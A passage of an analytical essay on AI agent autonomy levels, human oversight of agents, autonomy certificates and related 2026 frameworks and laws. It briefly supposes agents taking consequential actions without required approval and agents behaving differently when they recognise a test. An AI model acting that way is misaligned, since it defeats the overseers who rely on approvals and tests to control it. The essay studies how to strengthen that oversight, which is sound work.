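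On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per prompt. That number was about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

An approver's agent does the planning, so the average user in this sample is not an approver (L4). Nor is this user an operator (L1), because the agent decides how to do most of the work and takes many steps at a time. Collaborator (L2) is the best match, since both sides plan and the user can step in, though a true collaborator would also do more of the work. The average conceals a wide range, and the same person may move between several roles in one session:

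| What the user does | Closest role | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Decides what to build and leaves most of the execution to the agent | Collaborator (L2) | The user does little of the work |
| Comments on a plan the agent has written | Consultant (L3) | The user can also edit the plan directly |
| Answers a prompt for each command | Approver (L4) | The prompts aren't limited to consequential actions |
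| Approves everything automatically but interrupts and redirects the agent | None | An observer could not redirect it, and an approver would get requests |
| Turns off the prompts and doesn't watch | Observer (L5) | The user still has the controls of a lower level |

The fourth row shows the role the scheme leaves out, in which a person can object but does not have to give permission. Judging by the February study, experienced people commonly work this way.

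These mismatches affect what the 97% approval rate can show about approvers. Someone who has decided what to build has some idea which commands to expect, and can reasonably approve many of them with little scrutiny. An approver in Feng and colleagues' sense had no say in the plan, and so has less basis for judging each command. This could make real approvers worse than Claude Code's users at spotting a bad action, but they should also see far fewer prompts, which could make them better. The usage data don't show which effect is larger.

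The planning and execution shares also have limits. A model judged who made each decision, and every decision counts equally, even though one execution decision, such as deleting a database, may affect the user more than all the planning. Anthropic left out non-interactive use, in which people probably supervise less.

### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In August 2026, Mitchell and colleagues argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that poor oversight results largely from how companies design and deploy agents. In their account, the user wants the agent to finish a task but also has to guard against its mistakes. The agent produces plans, explanations and tool calls faster than anyone can read them, so people make quick judgments, such as trusting an explanation because it sounds fluent. Because the agent is usually right, they become less attentive over time.

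People who approve or observe an agent's work get less practice at doing that work, and eventually lose some of the knowledge they need to recognise an error. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, because operators become less prepared for the rare occasions when they have to step in as machines do more of the work.

Mitchell and colleagues add that training could make the problem worse. Developers often use people's reactions to improve their models. If tired users approve confident plans that are easy to skim, and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour such plans, even if no one intends it to. The next user then has even less reason to think before approving.

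The evidence for these steps is uneven. The experiments and usage data support the claim about attention fairly well. Mitchell and colleagues base the claim about loss of skill largely on research into other uses of AI, including essay writing and colonoscopy, and on developers' own accounts. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals dropped within a single session, so the cause could be ordinary tiredness that a break would cure. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training loop as a potential one and do not measure it in any agent.

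They propose remedies of six kinds:

- **Strategic friction:** users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- **Decision design:** the agent asks only about matters that need human judgment, and presents related actions together.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** the organisation checks whether people spend less and less time on reviews, and plants known errors to see if they catch them.
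- **Training:** people regularly do the underlying work without AI, and learn to notice when their attention is failing.
- **Workload:** people take breaks, rotate between tasks and share long periods of oversight.
- **Role design:** overseers have the right expertise, get credit for careful review and don't benefit from approving.

Mitchell and colleagues took most of these from research on other kinds of automation and did not test them on people who oversee agents. The evidence above best supports decision design, since users seem to examine whole plans more closely than isolated commands. A company could plant errors to repeat Anthropic's experiment with its own staff on real work, much as airport security already tests baggage screeners. But such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and an employer could use the results to judge performance.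 People who dislike the interruptions that friction adds will turn them off if they can, as many Claude Code users have done.

The advice on role design conflicts with the five user roles. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the approver is the user, who requested the work and usually wants it finished. Mitchell and colleagues would give the decision to someone with nothing to gain from approving it. A bank that followed their advice might have a second employee approve an agent's large transfers, but the scheme has no role for that employee.

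Mitchell and colleagues argue against the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They say that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up.

Anthropic's researchers argue in a February study that good oversight requires being in a position to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. If they are right, the poor results for approval prompts reflect a problem with the prompts rather than with human oversight. Developers should then stop asking people to approve each action, which they do badly, and build tools that show what the agent is doing and let users redirect it.

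Mitchell and colleagues also want people to make fewer, better-chosen decisions, with automatic checks for anything that needs no judgment. The two sides still disagree about whether people who no longer follow each step can tell when to intervene. The interruption data don't show whether they can, and the studies of people reading long records are discouraging.

In Anthropic's June study, sessions that ran into trouble still ended in verified success 15% of the time for expert users, compared with 4% for novices. Success was verified if there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Knowing the subject seems to help people rescue a failing run, and Mitchell and colleagues expect heavy users to lose that knowledge. But the study compares different people and doesn't track anyone's skill over time. A better test would be to plant errors in the same users' work over many months and check whether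 those who delegate the most become worse at catching them.

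## Autonomy certificates and other rules tied to a level

People who approve or observe an agent's work miss many of its mistakes, so it matters how much an agent may do without its user and who decides that. Feng and colleagues leave the decision to the developer but want an outside body to check it. That body would issue an autonomy certificate, a digital document stating the highest level at which a given agent may run in a given environment. The developer would store the certificate with the agent's metadata, where other developers and agents could read it.

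*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) had made a similar suggestion a few months earlier, listing certification among the functions that agents will need. Its certificates would cover claims such as which tools an agent can use, what data it collects and how much autonomy it is allowed. Feng and colleagues add a scale for autonomy and a procedure for checking an agent against it.

### From application to certificate

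The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer writes an autonomy case, which argues that the agent behaves at a stated level and no higher, and gives evidence of how it interacts with users.
2. The developer sends the case to the outside body, along with access to a working copy of the agent, set up privately for testing.
3. The body runs private evaluations to check whether the agent meets the objectives in the case.
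4. If it does, the body issues a certificate for the level in the case. If it doesn't, the body tells the developer and asks for a new version of the agent, the case or both.

The bookkeeper's Agent A, for example, pays suppliers and asks her to approve any payment above $5,000. Its autonomy case might present evidence that the agent never makes a larger payment without her approval, can't change the limit, and contacts her when it is stuck. The certificate would then describe the agent's model, prompts and tools, name the company's accounting system as the agent's environment, and give L4 as the maximum autonomy level.

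A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate, because it can alter how the agent interacts with its user. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, an agent gains a tool that can modify a database, so it may need approval in new situations. In another, an agent moves from a document editor to a shared whiteboard, where user and agent may find new tasks to hand each other. The developer would have to repeat the procedure, though it could be quicker after a minor update. The essay doesn't specify who decides what counts as minor, or how the body would withdraw a certificate from an agent that exceeded its level. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, however, covers revoking claims as well as making and verifying them.

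The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Feng and colleagues cite Cloudflare as a precedent, since it provides encryption and authentication certificates for websites that meet basic configuration requirements. The comparison makes certifying agents look a little easier than it is, because a computer can check a website's configuration in seconds, while an agent's behaviour depends on the task, the user and the model.

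### How an autonomy case differs from a safety case

The autonomy case copies its structure from the safety case, which is common in industries where failures kill people. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020) describes a safety case as a document in which developers explain, with evidence, why a system is acceptably safe to operate as intended in a defined environment. Both kinds of case set out objectives, arguments, evidence and the conditions under which they hold, but they make different claims. For Agent A, they might look like this:

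| | Safety case | Autonomy case |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent is acceptably safe for paying this company's suppliers | The agent runs at L4 or below in this company |
| Evidence | Error rates, the size of possible losses, how quickly the company can recover money | Records of when the agent asked, tests of the approval limit, a list of the user's controls |
| What would refute it | A realistic chance of a ruinous payment, even with approval | A payment above the limit that nobody approved |

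The autonomy case is still correct if the agent asks the bookkeeper before paying $400,000 to a fraudster and the bookkeeper approves. It is wrong if the agent pays a genuine $6,000 bill without asking, even though nobody has lost anything.

Feng and colleagues suggest that developers prepare autonomy cases and safety cases together and use one to support the other. For instance, an L3 autonomy case could support the claim that an agent is safe in some high-stakes settings because it consults its user before acting. That argument also assumes that the user's advice will be good enough to prevent harm, but an autonomy case contains no evidence about the user.

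### Three uses for a certificate

Evaluators could use an agent's certificate to decide what to focus on. Feng and colleagues suggest testing long-term planning more rigorously in L4 and L5 agents, because these plan alone. For L2 and L3 agents, they suggest concentrating on the parts that determine when and how the agent asks the user for feedback. This is a sensible way to divide a testing budget, though a planning error can also do damage at L3 if the user doesn't notice it.

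An autonomy certificate could also help developers combine agents. Feng and colleagues expect groups made up only of L1 agents or only of L5 agents to work badly, so a developer assembling a group needs to know each agent's level. This matters most when the agents come from different companies and the developer can't inspect their code.

The remaining use is to improve AI companies' safety frameworks, the internal rules that tie precautions to what a model can do. In the versions that Feng and colleagues cite, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework base some thresholds on whether a system can autonomously complete certain long tasks, such as carrying out AI research or earning its own revenue.

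### One approval away from earning revenue

Suppose evaluators ask an L4 agent and an L5 agent to earn money without human help. The L5 agent finds customers, opens a payment account and collects the income. The L4 agent also finds customers but stops before opening the account, because it needs approval and nobody is there to give it. Feng and colleagues argue that the two agents are about equally risky if one simple approval from a user would let the L4 agent start earning. A framework that records only success or failure would still rate the L4 agent as safer.

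If an L4 agent fails a test because the evaluators left out its user, the failure doesn't show that the agent is harmless when a user approves its actions. It would be better to run the task again with a user who approves everything, and report how many approvals the agent needed. Evaluators would know from the agent's autonomy certificate that this second run is necessary.

Whether the risks are equal depends on the user. An approval prompt offers no protection against a user who wants the agent to earn money by fraud, because that user is the one answering it. An honest user might refuse if the agent proposed something illegal, so the L4 agent would be somewhat safer, to the extent that users read what they approve. Few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment read carefully enough to refuse a dangerous command. Protection also depends on how often the agent needs approval. A user who must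 approve every sale has many more chances to object than one who only approves opening an account.

The example is therefore a reason not to use levels to measure risk, even when the people who proposed the levels do so. A level describes where a person could step in, but the damage an agent can do also depends on its tools, its task and its user's intentions. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations* makes the same point with two tools at the same level of autonomy, one that summarises administrative documents and one that explains a medical trial to people deciding whether to join. It recommends basing the strictness of the rules on both autonomy and impact.

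Paperwork can also be riskier than it sounds. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an agent that asks insurers to authorise treatment. It interprets a patient's records, matches them to the insurer's criteria and submits the request without a clinician reviewing the case. Any mistake is already in the insurer's system before anyone notices it.

### Users who change the settings

A certificate describes the agent as the issuer tested it, but users can change an agent's behaviour in seconds. Many Claude Code users do so by turning off its approval prompts. Liu and colleagues list such permission-bypass modes, which programmers call "YOLO" modes, among the risks of coding assistants.

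The problem is built into L4, which requires a control that lets users adjust when the agent asks for approval. If the bookkeeper raises her limit from $5,000 to $5 million, Agent A will hardly ever need her approval. It still has every control L4 requires, and its certificate still looks valid, but in daily use she is close to an observer.

Feng and colleagues could answer that they define autonomy by how the developer designed the agent, so a careless user doesn't change its level. That keeps the definition consistent but makes the certificate less useful to a supplier or a second agent that relies on it. A more practical answer is to certify a range of settings. Agent A's certificate could be valid only while the limit is $10,000 or less, and the program would refuse any higher setting. A company could lock the settings for its staff. A product that let every user switch off approval would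 be certified at the level it reaches with approval off. Many popular products would then accurately be given a high maximum level, though their makers might prefer not to advertise it.

### Models that change every few months

The model is part of the certified specification, so replacing it can invalidate the certificate. Developers replace models often, and a developer who rents one from another company may not control when it changes. Requiring a full round of testing for every update could make a certificate expire soon after it is issued, but treating updates as minor could leave a certificate that no longer describes the agent.

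The issuer can avoid much of the retesting after a model change by separating the limits that depend on the model from those that don't. If the payment tool blocks anything above $5,000 without an approval, a new model can't remove that block, so the issuer need not test it again. The issuer would have to retest whether the agent asks sensible questions, because that depends on the model. Such a certificate would cost less to renew at L4, where control relies mostly on approvals, than at L3, where the agent has to know when to consult its user.

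Copies cause a related problem. AI Frontiers, a publication on AI policy, points out that people can clone an agent, split it into different versions or merge it with another. A copy with one extra tool might carry the original's certificate. As a safeguard, the certificate could include a digital fingerprint of the agent's configuration, which anyone could check against the agent itself.

An agent can also become unsuitable for its level even if the agent itself hasn't changed. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* describes an agent that manages a patient's care over time. The independence it was first given may stop being reasonable as the patient's condition changes. The paper proposes a safety case that people reassess for each patient, with criteria for reducing or ending the agent's authority. A certificate that becomes invalid only when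 the agent or its environment changes would stay valid in this case, unless "environment" includes the patient.

### The difficulty of proving "no higher than"

A developer needs only some examples to show that an agent can run at L4. But to show that it never goes higher, the developer must rule out every case in which it should have asked and didn't, and no test can cover them all.

If an agent asks for approval before each of *n* independent consequential actions in a test, a statistical rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that its true rate of failing to ask is below about 3/*n*. After 300 faultless trials, the rate could still be as high as 1%, so an agent that takes 1,000 consequential actions a month could take about ten of them without permission. The issuer would need about 30,000 faultless trials to bring the limit down to one in 10,000. These figures assume that the test resembles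 real use and that the agent doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

Issuers can avoid most of these trials if the limit lies outside the model. In one version, which Safin and Balta call tool fencing, the tool checks each request against fixed rules and rejects a forbidden one before acting on it. An issuer could read the code of Agent A's payment tool and send it forbidden requests without running the model. Safin and Balta also describe write staging, in which the agent can only create a draft and a separate step makes it official.

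A limit on what an agent may do blocks only the actions that somebody thought to define. The false invoices of $900 in the bookkeeper's example would all pass a limit of $5,000 per payment, so the tool would also need a limit on the daily total. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026) criticises a risk-management profile from the University of California, Berkeley, on similar grounds. According to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*, the profile grades agents from L0 to L5 and requires an emergency shutdown, activity logs and role-based permissions at the top two levels. The Stanford article argues that these controls rely on agents taking separate actions that someone can review, whereas agents carry out long plans across many tools and other agents.

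Fences help least with a certificate at L3 or below, because no tool can detect every moment when the user's preferences matter, and models often fail to request information they lack. The developer could build in fixed pauses, for example after the plan and before the final report. An issuer could then confirm that the user always gets a chance to comment at those points, though this is a weaker claim than saying the agent always consults the user when it should.

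The issuer would also need a better test than the assisted evaluation, which can fail to distinguish the help an agent needs from the help it requests.

### Who pays the issuer

Feng and colleagues don't discuss who would pay for certificates. If developers pay and can choose the issuer, a strict issuer may lose customers to a lenient one. The issuer would also have a lot of discretion, since it chooses the tasks and the standard an agent has to meet.

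The closest existing arrangement to an autonomy certificate is AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Separate auditors collect evidence and write reports, but AIUC accredits them. The company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies being rated paid the agencies and some ratings were too generous.

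AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. The rating agencies lacked this incentive, but it applies only to losses the policy covers. An insurer can also accept a risky agent and charge a higher premium, which the certificate doesn't show.

A public body would not depend on fees from repeat customers, but it might be slow. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model bill for American states, drafted by the Cicero Institute, a policy group, that would license companies to provide medical care through AI, up to fully autonomous AI. If a state did not decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically get a provisional licence based on its own sworn statement. Idaho and Iowa considered earlier versions in 2026 and did not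 pass them. For autonomy certificates, the safer default would be to keep an agent at its present level until the body decides.

Publishing the test method and results would let other evaluators challenge a level that looked too low, whoever issued the certificate.

### Duties that rise with the level

Several frameworks from 2026 connect levels to duties without relying on certificates. In Liu and colleagues' TrustX framework, from July, a company assesses its own agents. On autonomy alone, L1 and L2 count as low risk, L3 and L4 as medium and L5 as high. The company also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as how many people a mistake would affect and whether anyone could undo it. A single 3 makes the agent high-risk, and only an agent with a 1 on every dimension is low-risk.

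| Risk | Examples of recommended controls |
|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, basic human oversight, audit logs |
| Medium | Limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch, closer monitoring |
| High | Validation by a third party, continuous monitoring, reports to regulators, possibly approval by the board |

An agent's level can therefore raise its risk rating but not lower it. Liu and colleagues' sample decision-support system is high-risk because it may handle regulated medical or financial data, even though it is at L1 to L2 and scores low on most dimensions.

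The scores are less reliable. Under the scoring rules, an agent with full authority to carry out transactions scores 3 on that dimension. Commerce agents handle purchases and payments, yet the sample one scores 1, the score for agents that only read or advise. A 3 would make it high-risk instead of medium. Liu and colleagues admit that scoring is subjective, and judging by this example, two companies could put the same agent in different tiers.

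*Separating Capability from Permission*, a paper by ExxonMobil engineers also from July, describes a process in which reviewers first rate an agent's capability. This rating sets an upper limit on the agent's Allowed Autonomy Level. The reviewers then ask whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the level if it isn't. If the risk is too high even at the lowest level, the developers have to redesign the system.

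The company describes two systems and runs both one level below the limit. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It could work unsupervised, but a bad repair might corrupt other data, so a person monitors the results and approves consequential steps. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It could carry out tasks under supervision, but it only gives advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company gives no figures on whether these restrictions prevented any errors, but it lists technical controls that keep the first system at its level, including a cap on repeated steps and logs that nobody can alter.

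In May, Safin and Balta added a second scale, for agency, to the five levels of autonomy. Agents at the bottom of this scale only work with text that someone gives them. Agents at the next levels can use safe internal tools, then read outside sources, then make changes that are easy to reverse. Agents at the top can make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments and official filings. An agent that reads new laws and posts summaries on an internal page can run at L5, because it can't alter any official record. An agent that files contracts should usually have a person involved. Of the frameworks here, this one deals most directly with the revenue example, because it grades the power to take payments separately from the need for approval.

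### Levels for clinical work

Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, proposed a scale for medical AI in November. They grade each combination of task and action within its workflow instead of the whole product, so the same system might only advise on a diagnosis but send routine reminders by itself. Their labels run from A0 to A4 and overlap with ExxonMobil's, which run from A1 to A5, although the meanings differ:

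| Label | ExxonMobil's allowed autonomy | Liu and Liu's clinical scale |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | None | The system provides information |
| A1 | The agent does one limited task when a person calls on it | The system gives advice |
| A2 | The agent gives advice, and people carry it out | The system prepares an action, and a person authorises it for that case |
| A3 | The agent carries out several steps under supervision | The system acts within set bounds, without authorisation for each case |
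| A4 | The agent pursues a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step | The system manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes |
| A5 | The agent runs by itself within agreed policies | None |

A hospital that bought an "A2" agent would get advice under the first scale and orders ready to send under the second.

Liu and Liu stress the boundary between A1 and A2, where the system begins to prepare actions it could carry out, and the boundary between A2 and A3, where it no longer needs a person's permission for each case. They would record what a system may do, and under which conditions, in an "automation scope of practice", much as a hospital defines what a nurse may do. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* explains how an institution could draw one up. The institution would divide the work into small tasks and sort them by risk, by how easily someone can check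 the result and by how much they depend on a doctor's judgment. The strictest category contains tasks that doctors may not delegate.

Liu and Liu also propose an "autonomy safety case", which differs from an autonomy case because it has to link the system's authority to evidence from the place where it will work and to the risks that remain. For an A3 system, an autonomy case would show only that the system stays within its bounds, while an autonomy safety case would also have to justify letting it act within them without permission. The autonomy safety case is more useful to a hospital but harder to write. They apply their scale to documented systems and invented scenarios, and say that independent researchers still have to find out whether people agree on the classifications and whether the scheme affects care.

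### Certificates that exist today

Nobody appears to have issued the kind of autonomy certificate Feng and colleagues proposed. The closest equivalents each lack an important part of it.

Companies already hold certificates under AIUC-1, a standard that uses third-party audits and technical tests. ai-era's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki page, lists UiPath, Intercom and ElevenLabs among the holders. The standard has more than 50 controls in six areas, and AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, between annual audits. Sensiba, one of the audit firms, says that an auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, the standard also covers unauthorised tool calls, human review of flagged outputs and formal approval processes. These requirements overlap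 with what an autonomy case would need to show, but the published descriptions don't mention a maximum level of autonomy. Zeltser says the standard doesn't define "AI agent", and advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered.

Accenture promises in its documentation that the agents it certifies come with "maturity-based autonomy labeling", but this is the consulting company's own scheme, not an independent judgment.

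A technical format for autonomy certificates may be ready before their content is decided. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes adding information about agents to X.509 certificates, the type that websites use to prove their identity. The certificate would list the agent's owner, its capabilities, a trust level, limits on delegation and an address for checking whether the issuer has revoked the certificate. An autonomy level would be easy to add. The proposal is an individual's draft that expires in January 2027 unless its author renews it.

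### What laws require instead

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight based on a system's use rather than its level of autonomy. Article 14, as quoted in safeaipro's *AI human oversight*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while in use. This requirement covers an L2 agent with a high-risk use but not an L5 agent with a harmless one.

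The five roles allow an L4 agent's only approver to be another AI agent, but the words "natural persons" rule this out. "Effectively" is harder to interpret. A log and an off-switch might satisfy the requirement for a slow, reversible process, but hardly for one that finishes before anyone has read the log. The *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, offers practical recommendations, but it isn't binding, and AESIA wrote it while the harmonised European standards were awaiting approval.

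The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, comes closer to a rule about levels. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This would be directly relevant to an L5 agent that refused loans. The wording alone doesn't settle whether the right would still apply if an employee approved every refusal without reading it.

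A draft law in Utah addresses that question for medicine. The state published it for comment on 24 November 2026, for the 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes three classes of medical AI, which differ in how far a system may go before a clinician is involved. "Assistive" systems can draft notes or propose a diagnosis, but a licensed provider must decide on any clinical action. "Directive" systems may act before the provider checks, if they follow an approved protocol. "Integrated autonomous" systems can diagnose patients, treat them and prescribe drugs "without meaningful review".

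Under the Utah rule, a review is meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluates the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches that patient. A clinic could therefore make a system autonomous by having a doctor click through the prompts, even if the developer designed the system to require approval. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the same system would stay at L4, because its level depends on its design. The Utah rule is closer to what protects the patient, but to enforce it the state would need evidence of how doctors actually review outputs. Neither an autonomy case nor a test of the agent can supply that evidence.
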